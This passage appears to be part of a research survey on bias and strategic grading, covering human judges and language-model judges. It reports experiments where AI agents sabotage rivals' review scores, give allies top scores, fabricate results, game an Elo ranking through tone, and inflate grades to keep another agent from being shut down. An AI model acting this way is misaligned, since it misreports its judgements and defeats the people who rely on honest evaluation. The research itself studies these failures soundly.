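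### Buyers, sellers, hosts and guests

Ratings matter more in online marketplaces because they affect future sales. Buyers and sellers on eBay used to rate each other publicly, and each could see the other's rating before responding, so a seller could answer a complaint with a negative rating for the buyer. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2013) uses feedback patterns from eBay and other platforms to describe how this reciprocity distorts reputations. In the paper's laboratory markets, changing how feedback reached the other side made reputations more accurate and trade more efficient. In 2008, eBay stopped letting sellers give buyers negative ratings. This ended the retaliation but also prevented sellers from warning each other about bad buyers.

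Records of two-sided ratings can understate the problem of retaliation. Unhappy buyers who fear it keep quiet, so neither side receives a negative rating. If the threat silences every unhappy buyer, the records look the same as those of a market where every buyer was satisfied.

Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz studied a large experiment on Airbnb, which lets travellers rent homes from private hosts. They compared two randomly chosen groups. In one, a review became visible as soon as someone submitted it. In the other, the website hid it until both the host and the guest had written theirs. Hiding the first review reduced both retaliation and the return of favours, and ratings fell as a result. People also wrote more reviews, partly because they were curious about what the other side had written.

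This is better evidence of retaliation than the CrowdGrader figures. With random assignment, the stays in both groups were equally good on average, so bad experiences alone can't explain a difference between them. But the policy did not make it noticeably easier for guests and hosts to avoid bad partners.

In terms of Levine's model, hiding the reviews until both are in turns sequential grading into simultaneous grading. This removes the first grader's incentive to inflate a score to influence the second, but it doesn't remove inflation from general kindness. The method suits Airbnb because a host and a guest rarely meet twice. When the same graders meet every week, each can read last week's scores before giving this week's, so revealing both at once only delays retaliation or reward until the next round.

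### Figure-skating judges

Judges at figure-skating competitions do meet repeatedly, and their names have been public since 2016. They don't compete, but they come from the same national federations as some of the skaters. Earlier research found that judges give skaters from their own country higher marks. Students in the Stanford online course also gave work from their own country grades that were 3.6% higher, even though they couldn't see names. Kulkarni and colleagues list several possible reasons, including that students better understood designs for their own surroundings, or that they guessed the author's country and "voted" for it.

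Liu and Shen (2026), in *Taste or Strategy?*, tried to separate these explanations in skating, using 206,983 sets of marks from 620 judges over ten seasons. They compared each judge's marks with those the other judges gave the same performance, so the quality of the performance can't explain the differences. They also adjusted for judges who are strict or lenient with everyone.

The clearest test uses the second part of a competition, where the skaters with the best results so far go last. Liu and Shen define a close rival as a skater from another country who starts within three places of the judge's compatriot. If the compatriot has already skated, they consider her still in contention if she was in the top eight after the first part and is among the top three so far in the second.

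| Skater | Judge's mark compared with the other judges', as % of the scale | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The judge's compatriot | +1.69 | 0.06 |
| Rival who skates before the compatriot | −0.26 | 0.03 |
| Rival who skates after, compatriot still in contention | −0.26 | 0.05 |
| Rival who skates after, compatriot out of contention | +0.01 | 0.03 |

Judges don't penalize rivals when doing so can no longer help their compatriot. Rivals who skate before the compatriot also lose marks, which fits strategic judging because the compatriot's result is still open. A judge who simply disliked another country's style would mark its skaters down in all three situations.

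Honest judging could explain only part of this pattern. A judge who admired a compatriot's performance might find the next skater disappointing by comparison, and compatriots who perform well are also the ones who stay in contention. But this can't explain the penalty for rivals who skate before the compatriot, because the judge hasn't yet seen the compatriot's second performance. The penalty also grows when the compatriot starts later, and so has a better chance of a medal.

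A second test uses competitions that draw the starting order of the first part at random. Judges gave compatriots who skated first a bonus of 1.99% of the scale, and those who skated last a bonus of 1.29%. National taste shouldn't depend on a random draw, so Liu and Shen conclude that at least a fifth of the average bonus has another cause. They suggest that judges add more when they don't yet know how much the compatriot will need. This conclusion is less secure than the one about rivals, because a judge who has seen few performances may also rely more on an honest prior opinion of a familiar skater.

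Some of the records suggest that judges react to each other. In the four seasons before the 2022 Olympics, judges gave their compatriots a larger bonus when close rivals also had judges from their own countries on the panel. The bonus was larger still when the other judges had a reputation for bias. These judges may have inflated their marks to offset the inflation they expected from others. Similarly, the envelope students who expected honest counts cheated less.

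The evidence that judges trade votes is much weaker. After accounting for earlier results, choreographers and other signs of quality, Liu and Shen found no significant favouritism in total scores towards the compatriots of other judges on the panel. Their estimate was 0.135% of the scale, compared with 0.27% before those adjustments. The larger figure could be too high because federations may prefer to send judges to competitions where they expect their skaters to do well. A smaller effect remained in the marks for artistic components, where courtesy towards a colleague would look the same as an exchange of favours.

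A penalty of 0.26% is small, about 0.4 points on a 150-point scale from one judge, before the panel's marks are averaged. But on average, 2.4 of a skater's judges have a compatriot among the skater's close rivals, and the penalties add up. Liu and Shen simulated new judging panels for the 2026 Olympics and found that a different couple won the ice-dance title in 45% to 57% of the simulations. The range depends on how they modelled honest disagreement between judges, so bias isn't responsible for every change.

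Skating discards the highest and lowest marks, as CrowdGrader's Olympic average does, but this barely helps against small distortions. Suppose nine judges' honest marks are 71, 72, 73 and so on up to 79. Without the two extremes, the average is 75. If the judge whose honest mark is 75 gives 77 instead, the average rises by 0.29 points, slightly more than the 0.22 points if all nine marks counted. If the same judge gives 85, the system discards that mark but now counts the 79. The average still rises by 0.57 points, about half the increase without trimming. Liu and Shen recommend keeping judges from the leading skaters' federations off the panel where possible.

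Supervision may also have reduced national bias. The average bonus judges gave compatriots fell from 2.43% of the scale in the two seasons up to 2018 to 1.92% in the next period, and to 1.44% from the 2021/22 season onwards. The first fall followed the suspension of two judges for national bias at the 2018 Olympics and a new duty to report suspected bias at every competition. The second coincided with more detailed checks. But the marking scale also changed in 2018, and every judge faced the new rules at the same time, so there is no comparison group to show which change mattered.

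### When a conference lost its anonymity

Skating judges have known since 2016 that everyone can see the marks they give, but reviewers for the machine learning conference ICLR 2026 expected to stay anonymous. In November 2025, a software fault at OpenReview, the website that manages the conference's reviews, exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs, who oversee the reviewers and recommend decisions. The leak happened while authors and reviewers were still discussing the papers and reviewers could still change their scores.

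This could have been an unusually good test of the effects of anonymity. The papers and reviewers stayed the same, and only the authors' knowledge of who wrote their reviews changed. Many authors also reviewed for the same conference, so some might have been able to retaliate against a reviewer who gave them a low score by giving that reviewer a low score too.

The organisers, with good reason, restored the reviews and scores to what they had been before the discussion and gave the papers to new area chairs. This removed any gain from pressuring a reviewer to raise a score, but it also removed changes that reviewers had made for honest reasons. The final decisions therefore can't show how many authors would have retaliated or how many reviewers would have given in. Even the discarded changes would be hard to interpret, because reviewers normally raise some scores after reading the authors'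 replies, and there was no comparable group of papers whose reviewers stayed anonymous. People who had learned reviewers' names still knew them after the reset, and the same people review each other's work at the next conference.

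## Tests of AI judges with nothing at stake

Records of human grading are hard to interpret because the graders have rivals, friends and careers. Researchers who test language-model judges can remove most of these complications by hiding names, giving the judge no memory of earlier judgements and attaching no consequences to the score. Even then, the judges favour some answers for reasons unrelated to quality. A claim that AI graders are acting strategically therefore needs evidence of bias beyond what these tests find.

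### Twelve models grade each other

*AGENTS-AS-PEERS* comes closest to real peer grading, although nothing happened to a model that ranked low. Margalit and colleagues collected the 55,440 peer grades three times. The ranking comes from a run that hid the models' names and put their answers in random order. A second run showed the names, and a third hid them but always listed the models' answers in the same order.

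To check the grades against known answers, Margalit and colleagues had the same models answer and grade 264 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, and 611 mathematics problems from GSM8K. On TruthfulQA, the correlation between models' accuracy and their average grades from peers was 0.904, compared with only 0.538 for the average grades they gave themselves. Squaring these correlations shows that peer grades account for about 82% of the variance in accuracy between models, and self-grades for 29%. On GSM8K, the correlation for peer grades was 0.873.

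These correlations compare twelve averages, in which errors on hundreds of answers largely cancel out. Grades for individual answers are less reliable. One researcher marked a sample of answers to questions the models had written, and on 540 of them the marks correlated with the average peer grade at only 0.52. About 90% of the sampled answers earned at least a 7, and such limited variation tends to lower a correlation.

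The score changes when names became visible are averages over eleven judges, so they could reflect a strong reaction to a name by one rival or a slight reaction by all of them. The order of the answers also affected scores, and the model whose answers always came first scored 0.39 points higher than it did in random order. A single saboteur among eleven judges would have to take 4.3 points off each of a rival's answers to lower its average by that much. But only one model came first in the fixed order, so some of the 0.39-point gain may be specific to that model.

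### Strict judges and lenient judges

The models that gave the lowest grades tended to receive the highest ones, with a correlation of −0.685. Sabotage would produce this pattern, but so would honest grading. In the honest round of the four-agent example, A grades works of quality 7, 6 and 5 and gives an average of 6, while D grades works of quality 8, 7 and 6 and gives an average of 7. A gives the lowest average because it doesn't grade its own work, which is the best of the four. If every grader were perfectly accurate, the correlation would be exactly −1.

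The judges differed in strictness, but this hardly affected the ranking because every judge graded every rival. When Margalit and colleagues rescaled each judge's grades to the same average and spread, no model moved more than two places and the top five kept their order.

Strictness matters much more when a work has only one or two reviewers. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 papers. Four gave 80% to 99% of the papers a "weak accept" or better, while Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet did so for only 7% to 17%. For comparison, the conference ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of its valid submissions. If Sonnet and one of the generous models reviewed each other's papers, Sonnet would seem to be sabotaging a model that had just praised its work. An observer would have to look at Sonnet's other reviews to see that it is strict in general.

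In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) propose a rota that gives each judge an equal share of every model's answers, which cancels fixed differences in strictness at no extra cost. In their tests on general conversation, a single judge disagreed with the full panel about which model came first 51% of the time, compared with 20% for the rota. But the rota can't remove a preference that all the judges share.

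### Favouring the family

A judge that prefers its own answers can also prefer those of other models in its family, meaning related models from the same developer. Such preferences are hard to measure. In Zhu and colleagues' conversation test, a small Qwen model ranked itself joint first, although the panel ranked it last. However, it gave all five models average scores between 7.87 and 8.02. A judge that can hardly tell good answers from bad ones will overrate the weakest model, which in this case was itself. In a second test, on mental-health conversations, the Qwen model ranked itself last, in agreement with all the other judges.

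In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show how the usual measure of family preference goes wrong. They had one judge from each of four open model families compare answers from every pair of families, on 194 prompts and in both orders. No judge evaluated its own answers. The winning answer received one point, but if the winner changed with the order, each answer received half a point.

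The usual measure of favouritism subtracts a judge's average support for the other families from its support for its own, so it also reflects differences in answer quality. By this measure, Qwen's judge appeared to favour its own family strongly, giving it 62% of the available points and the others 46%, while Yi's judge appeared impartial, giving Yi 49.7% and the others 50.1%. The panel as a whole rated Qwen's answers the best and Yi's the worst, so Awuni and colleagues instead compared how different judges scored the same family.

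| Family being judged | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference, in points | Usual measure, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | 0 |

Yi's judge favored its own model as much as Qwen's did. It gave Yi about half the points, while the other judges gave it 42%.

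Much of this preference may be a preference for familiar text. A language model assigns a probability to each successive word or part of a word, and more familiar text gets higher probabilities. These probabilities were typically about 50% for text from the judge's own family and 25% for text from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, since familiar text may have other qualities that the judge favors.

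The four families date from 2024, but newer judges have preferences too. In September 2026, the team behind Arena, a website where users vote on pairs of anonymous answers, published an analysis of twelve models judging 1,460 such pairs. According to the summary in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), most judges favoured their own answers and those of sibling models.

Han and Kim ran a similar test with five judges and 4,000 older Arena contests. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more or less each judge supported three companies' models than human voters did.

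| Judge | Anthropic's models | Google's models | OpenAI's models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 |

Flash-Lite favours Google's models, but Anthropic's Haiku has almost the same preferences, so most of Flash-Lite's preference probably isn't loyalty to Google. Sonnet favours Google's models slightly more than Anthropic's. The largest preference in the table is that of Luna, an OpenAI model, for Anthropic's models. In a real contest, this could be mistaken for a secret alliance. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off and agreed with voters only slightly more often than chance, which may explain its unusually large preference.

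Family preference also varies between tasks. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions without seeing who wrote them. Judges placed their own family's answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families placed them. Seven of the eight still favoured their own answers when the instructions left out the marking criteria. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found no such favouritism when judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google assessed AI-written reviews of scientific papers. Reviews from a judge's own family did 1.37 percentage points worse with that judge in astrophysics, and about the same in machine learning. The judges had to decide whether a review had detected a particular point, which depends less on taste than ranking whole answers does. That may explain the difference, but the studies differ in many other ways.

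### Separating taste from quality

Comparing judges' scores for the same answers controls for differences in quality only if the other judges are a fair standard. If they all undervalue something Yi's answers do well, Yi's judge may be the accurate one. Researchers have therefore looked for standards outside the panel.

One way to estimate the true quality of answers is to use human ratings. *Play Favorites* (2025) used expert ratings of answers to almost 600 prompts and a regression that allows for each judge's strictness, and still found that judges favoured themselves and their model families. When Awuni and colleagues added the consensus of two human annotators to their analysis, the family effect was almost unchanged. But the annotators agreed on only two thirds of the items, so they could have missed small differences in quality. *Beyond the Surface*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, similarly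 uses "gold judgments" as a stand-in for true quality.

An answer key is a firmer standard for judging self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, point out that earlier studies relied mainly on subjective tasks, where nobody can say whether a strong model prefers its own answers because they are better. When answers can be verified, a judge's vote for its own answer is harmful only if that answer is wrong.

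Even these harmful votes don't always show self-preference, because a judge that got a question wrong will often consider the wrong answer correct, whoever gives it. Puig-Hall and Oozeer (2026) therefore compare how often a judge votes for its own wrong answers with how often it votes for wrong answers from other models. If the figures were 60% and 55%, a measure without this comparison would count the full 60% as self-preference, but only five percentage points would depend on who wrote the answer. Puig-Hall and Oozeer estimate that mistaking a judge's errors for self-preference could account for 89.6% of the error in measuring self-preference.

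The remaining preference seems to depend partly on judges recognising their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, trained models to be better or worse at recognising their own summaries, and their self-preference rose or fell accordingly. Swapping the labels that showed who wrote each summary reversed the preference for some models and data sets. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, reduced self-preference by replacing a few words with synonyms. When they removed the differences in style more thoroughly, the preference came back, perhaps because the judge still agreed with the content.

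Judges can also favour models from other companies. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) found that judges favour models trained on text from the judge or related models. If one company trains its model on another company's outputs, the two products may rate each other highly even if they have never interacted.

### Reading the other reviews

Judges on a panel often see what others have said about a work. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) separates how these opinions affect the answer from how they affect the judge. A model first answered a question alone. It then read the opinions of six named people, who were all right, all wrong or evenly split, and answered again. Wrong opinions misled the models much more than correct ones helped them.

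Six judges then rated the same revised answer twice, once on its own and once with the six opinions attached. Attaching the opinions made the group's influence look larger with some judges and smaller with others. The judges were also unsure of the facts. They gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 to only 73.3% of the answers that Guerra and colleagues knew to be correct, compared with 97.5% when the judges could see the correct answer.

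Suppose a researcher testing for retaliation adds the line "Agent B gave your work a 4" to a judge's instructions, and the judge's score for B's work falls. The judge may be retaliating, or the presence of a low number or a critical remark may alone have lowered the score. The experiment needs a control condition with an equally negative line that gives the judge no reason to retaliate, such as "Agent B gave agent C's work a 4".

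Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, studied eight models from different families as they reviewed 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025, read rebuttals and discussed the papers. On their own, the models agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as other humans did. But after the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together without moving closer to the human ratings, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026).

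The same errors then reached the final decision. When nine AI decision-makers read the AI reviews, all nine disagreed with the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of the papers, compared with 5.8% when they read the human reviews. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because the conferences based their decisions on those same human reviews, and a conference's decision isn't necessarily right. But the reviewers' scores converged regardless of who was right. Someone who saw only the scores before and after the discussion might suspect that the reviewers had made a deal, although none of them had anything to gain.

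Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses that the reviews had missed, and telling the models not to conform. No remedy both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

### How many votes is a panel worth?

Reviewers don't have to read each other's work to make the same mistakes. Suppose that *k* judges are equally noisy, and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the panel's average error is then the variance for one judge multiplied by (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. For *n* independent judges, the multiplier would be 1/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

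*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured *r* for nine models from seven companies. Each model decided whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had given. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. With the same correlation, 100 judges would be equivalent to 2.52 votes, and no panel could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.56.

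A typical judge was wrong on about a third of the pairs. If the judges' errors had been independent apart from the difficulty of the questions, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. Some of these verdicts may be defensible, because a third of the pairs were drawn from those on which people disagreed most. Still, anyone who assumed that the judges were independent would take the 51 pairs as strong evidence of collusion.

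Peer prediction would reward the judges for these shared errors. However, the correlation of 0.609 between Margalit and colleagues' judges does not belong in the formula, because it compares their scores rather than their errors. Two good judges' scores should correlate, since some answers are better than others.

Shared errors also affect more realistic tasks. Together, the eight AI reviewers in Wei and colleagues' study scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans. They missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, though this measure gives them no credit for weaknesses that only they noticed. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) also found excessive agreement among AI reviewers of ICLR 2026 papers, both on the same paper and across different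 papers. Having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores. An AI reviewer that seems to favour another agent's paper may therefore only be responding to the prose.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared over 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

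Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, argues that models fail together mostly because some questions are hard. Across 27,842 questions, a measure of agreement between models had a median of 0.498, but after an adjustment for difficulty the median remaining correlation was −0.018. Kohli, however, found that difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. Kohli calls a question hard if people disagree about it, whereas Zinner's adjustment infers difficulty from the models' own failures. A question that is easy for people but fools nearly every model therefore counts as hard in Zinner's analysis. The adjustment then removes the shared misconception from the remaining correlation, even though it is just as harmful to a panel of AI graders.

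### Telling a motive from a habit

Most of the patterns that would make an organiser suspicious can occur even when the judges have nothing at stake. Two models may give each other high marks because each finds the other's text familiar. A strict reviewer may appear to punish a generous one, and a panel may unanimously reject good work. A large effect doesn't prove a motive either, since Luna's preference for Anthropic's models is larger than any family effect Awuni and colleagues measured.

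These habits can't explain a score that changes only because the stake has changed, as the figure-skating judges' marks for rivals did. Two judges with similar styles may like each other's work, which can look like returned favours. An experimenter can rule this out by randomly choosing the grade each judge receives, since shared taste should not make a judge more generous after receiving a higher grade by chance.

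A change in score isn't enough to show strategic grading if the experimenter changed the wording along with the stake. A strategic judge should respond differently to opposite incentives described in equally dramatic words, but Gupta and colleagues' judges became more lenient under every warning. The simulated conference reviewers come closer to meeting this standard, since they marked outsiders down less once only their own papers counted.

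## Experiments in which AI graders have rivals, allies or something to lose

*When Reviews Gate Access* simulates a conference in which every reviewer competes with the authors it reviews. Li and colleagues ran most of their simulations with simple programs, then had language models play the same game in 90 conferences, some with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and some with Qwen3.7-Flash. In each conference, fifty agents wrote papers and reviewed one another's work over ten rounds. Four reviewers scored each paper, and the top 27% were accepted. Most of the conferences included two rings of five allied agents. The conferences differed in whether reviewers could sabotage rivals, give allies the top score, or do both.

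The agents never read a paper. For each review, the prompt gave the agent its honest score and listed the other scores it could submit. It could mark a rival's paper down by two levels or give an ally's paper the highest score on the scale. The prompt also included a warning that any false score carried a 1% risk of an audit, followed by a two-round ban. Outsiders can't normally see *h*, the grader's honest opinion, but here the prompt supplied it, so an agent that submitted the lower score hadn't misjudged the paper.

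### Ring members mark outsiders down

In the conferences that allowed both kinds of false score, the prompt normally told ring members to maximise their whole ring's acceptances, while everyone else tried to maximise only their own. The table shows how often reviewers sabotaged a rival when they had the chance.

| Model and submission limit | Outside rings | Ring members | Ring members counting only their own papers |
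| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, fixed limit | 12% | 75% | 39% |
| DeepSeek, limit rises with past scores | 20% | 80% | – |
| Qwen, fixed limit | 13% | 30% | 26% |
| Qwen, limit rises with past scores | 11% | 32% | – |

Part of the difference between members and outsiders makes sense, since a member who counts five agents' acceptances has more to gain from an outsider's rejection. The last column shows the results without that incentive. The gap between members and other reviewers shrank from 63 percentage points to 28 for DeepSeek, so 44% of it remained. Qwen's gap was much smaller to begin with, and it shrank from 17 points to 12, so 71% remained. These shares are rough because each condition had only five conferences, and they ranged from 36% to 58% for DeepSeek and from 49% to 90% for Qwen.

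A program with the same selfish goal that calculated its expected acceptances behaved differently, taking 14% of its chances to sabotage inside rings and 17% outside. The payoffs therefore don't explain why language models in a ring kept marking outsiders down.

The language models also responded weakly when the stakes changed. The calculating program's sabotage rate rose from 10% to 61% when past scores determined how many papers an author could submit. In the conferences that allowed only sabotage, DeepSeek's rate rose from 12% to 20%, and Qwen's fell from 14% to 10%. DeepSeek therefore showed a little strategic grading here, in the sense of scores moving toward the grader's interest, and Qwen showed none. Qwen may not have followed the rules closely, since in about half of its decisions as an author it asked for more than its budget or submission limit allowed.

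Cheating as an author didn't predict cheating as a ring member. Qwen agents fabricated results in more than half of the papers they wrote, and DeepSeek agents in fewer than 1%, but DeepSeek agents sabotaged more readily as ring members.

With both models, ring members gave allies' papers the top score about 95% of the time, including when they were instructed to count only their own papers. A selfish reviewer might do this in the hope of a return favour, since the game had, according to the prompt, a 90% chance of continuing after each round, or simply to keep the pact described in the prompt. When DeepSeek agents chose their own allies, they kept 77% to 86% of their pacts, depending on the rules, and renewed 58% of their ties from one round to the next.

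In DeepSeek's conferences, sabotage raised the total quality of accepted papers by about 8% with a fixed submission limit and 15% with the other rule, probably because authors submitted more papers. They held back all their papers in 13% of decisions without sabotage and 7% with it (28% and 16% under the other rule). A conference that accepts a fixed share of submissions accepts more papers when it receives more, so the total quality can rise even if its choices get worse.

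### Why a ring multiplies the gain

Belonging to a ring gives a reviewer more motive for sabotage. If *Q* rejected papers are equally likely to take the place that sabotage frees, a reviewer who wrote *q* of them gains *q*/*Q* of an acceptance on average. In a ring of *k* members who each wrote *q* of them, a member who counts the whole ring's acceptances gains *kq*/*Q*. The audit risk stays the same because the audit depends only on the score.

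In the earlier example with 100 papers and 27 places, a lone saboteur needed more than about a one-in-three chance of getting the rival's paper rejected. A one-in-14 chance is enough for a member of a ring of five, and a one-in-55 chance is enough for a member of a ring of 20.

Favours and sabotage do different damage. In the simulations with programs, making 1% of reviews favours changed 4.4% of the list of accepted papers, while making 1% sabotage changed 0.7%. But sabotage lowered the correlation between scores and quality by 0.20, and favours left it intact. A favour goes to a particular paper that may be close to the cutoff, whereas sabotage spreads errors over everyone's papers without helping anyone in particular.

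### Random assignment and bidding

A ring can only do favours if its members get to review each other's papers. Let *A* be the number of reviewers in the pool, *R* the number who review each paper, and *m* the number of allies its author has. If the conference assigns reviewers at random, the expected number of allies among them is

*E* = *Rm*/(*A* − 1).

Li and colleagues prove that the probability *P* of at least one ally lies between two limits:

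1 − e^(−*E*) ≤ *P* ≤ *E*.

The lower limit comes from the chance of drawing no ally. The first reviewer is not an ally with probability 1 − *m*/(*A* − 1). If that happens, one fewer non-ally remains, so the next reviewer is slightly more likely to be an ally. The chance of drawing no ally in *R* attempts is therefore at most (1 − *m*/(*A* − 1))^*R*, which is at most e^(−*E*). The upper limit holds because the chance of at least one ally can't exceed the expected number of allies. Since *E* falls as the pool grows, a member of a ring of fixed size is less likely to draw an ally at a larger conference.

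Bidding removes this protection. Suppose the conference grants each ally's bid with probability *π* before it fills the remaining places at random. All *m* bids fail with probability (1 − *π*)^*m*, so

*P* ≥ 1 − (1 − *π*)^*m*.

The size of the pool doesn't appear in this formula. The table applies both results to papers with four reviewers.

| Reviewers in the pool | Ring of 5, random | Ring of 20, random | Ring of 5, 10% of bids granted | Ring of 20, 10% of bids granted |
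| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 15% | 58% | at least 34% | at least 86% |
| 1,000 | 1.6% | 7.4% | at least 34% | at least 86% |
| 10,000 | 0.16% | 0.76% | at least 34% | at least 86% |

An ally's top score got a paper accepted only if the paper was near the cutoff, as about 31% of papers were in the random-assignment simulations. In a pool of 10,000, a ring of 20 got 0.24% of its papers accepted through favours under random assignment. With bidding, that share was 43% when the conference granted 10% of allies' bids and 71% when it granted 30%. To keep a paper's chance of being assigned an ally below 10% for this ring, the conference could grant no more than about one bid in 180.

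Panels of AI graders are usually far too small for random assignment to help much. If two of twelve models are allies and four models grade each answer, each ally grades the other's answer 36% of the time, rising to 100% if every model grades all the others. Discarding the highest and lowest scores is an easy partial remedy, which removed 31% of a ring's advantage in simulated pools of 50.

Large rings also hurt small ones. When rings of 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 agents coexisted in one pool, agents in rings of five or fewer did worse than they would have if nobody had colluded. They would therefore benefit from a rule against all rings, although leaving their own ring might not help them.

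### Agents that the prompt tells to promote a paper

*CABAL* also simulates the bidding and the reviews. Its 140 reviewers had the profiles of real researchers, and a DeepSeek model played all of them. The 100 papers were invented, with authors drawn from 92 of the reviewers. Each conference ran once with honest reviewers and once with rings of two or three reviewers who knew which papers to promote. The papers, expertise and assignment rules were the same in both runs.

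The rings bid as high as they could on their allies' papers. This got the intended reviewer assigned in 62% to 64% of cases, compared with 18% to 23% when the same reviewers bid honestly. Ring members then scored allies' papers about two points higher on a ten-point scale than honest reviewers of the same papers did (2.21 points with about 18 colluders and 1.99 with about 47). The average of a paper's three scores rose by almost 0.9 points compared with the honest conference, but it hardly changed when no ally was assigned to the paper.

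The prompt told ring members to promote these papers, so the two points partly measure obedience. We can't infer from them whether a model with an ally would think of doing it a favour, but they do show how much a favour can achieve if it gets past random assignment. The damage was local. Of the 30 papers an independent grader had rated highest, about 23 were among the 30 with the best review scores in the honest conference, compared with 22 to 23 when there were colluders.

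The rings were also hard to detect from their bids, because the colluders had real expertise in the papers they promoted and honest experts bid on the same papers. One search for dense groups of bidders caught 16 of the 18 colluders, but only by flagging 89 reviewers.

### Reviewers who compete for a rating

Rivalry can distort reviews even when reviewers can't mark each other down. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash play six reviewers with fixed personalities, including a careful expert, a harsh critic, a bluffer and a lazy skimmer. In each of 30 rounds, three of them reviewed two real conference submissions. An area chair, played by the same model, decided on the papers and ranked the reviewers. The top-ranked reviewer gained 100 rating points and the bottom-ranked reviewer lost 100.

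In one version, nobody saw the ratings, and in another, only the chair did. In a third, the reviewers also learned how their own ratings had changed and could revise their strategy to raise them. The percentages Huang and colleagues report correspond to 60 papers, 22 of which deserved acceptance by the study's standard.

| Who saw the ratings | Good papers accepted, of 22 | Weak papers accepted, of 38 | Correct decisions |
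| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 17 | 22 | 55% |
| The chair | 19 | 17 | 67% |
| The chair and the reviewers | 14 | 10 | 70% |

Showing reviewers their ratings cut the number of acceptances from 36 to 24. Huang and colleagues found that the critic and the bluffer regained some of their rating by changing their tone, confidence and choice of points, without consistently writing better reviews. It seems the chair preferred reviews that looked rigorous, and the reviewers learned to write reviews that way. The five good papers lost between the second and third versions could be due to chance, given so few papers.

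Competition can make graders harsher simply because whoever ranks them rewards harshness. This isn't sabotage, since the reviewers had no say in each other's ratings, but an observer who saw scores fall after a ranking was introduced might well suspect it.

### When a low grade shuts another agent down

The consequences for the agent being graded may also influence a grader's score. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), by a team led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, tested this in eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the scenarios involved tampering with settings or copying files, but two were ordinary grading tasks. The team's follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes them in detail.

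In the first task, the model writes a report on the finances of another AI agent at a fictional company and grades the agent from A to C. A spreadsheet shows steady losses, which should get a C under the company's guidelines, and an agent that gets a C will be shut down. In the second task, the model scores 20 of the other agent's answers. The company's policy is to shut down any agent whose average is below a threshold, such as 80%, and the answers fall short of it.

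Before grading, the model reads a memory file about 47 rounds of games it has supposedly played with the other agent. In one condition the games went well (a trust score of 9.5 out of 10), in another they were mixed (5.2), and in a third they went badly (2.1). The model receives no instruction to protect anyone.

Some models raised the grade above the threshold. Across the scenarios, all eight protected the other agent in some way, and they did so more when it had been cooperative. A later replication with five of the eight models found the same trend in most scenarios, although Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the original results by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. The four models in that comparison protected the employee about as much as they protected an AI. But with roughly 50 runs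 per condition, a difference of less than about 20 points could easily go unnoticed.

This kind of inflation is strategic grading if the model raises the score because of the consequences a low score would have, even though the model gains nothing. The tasks leave little room for honest disagreement, at least where the answers are factual or the spreadsheet shows a loss every month.

### Loyalty, leniency or the wording

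The result with human employees counts against loyalty to other AI systems as an explanation. Loyalty to a good partner fits better, since inflation grew with the trust score. But models also protected agents that had treated them badly, which suggests a second motive, perhaps a reluctance to cause anyone's shutdown or dismissal.

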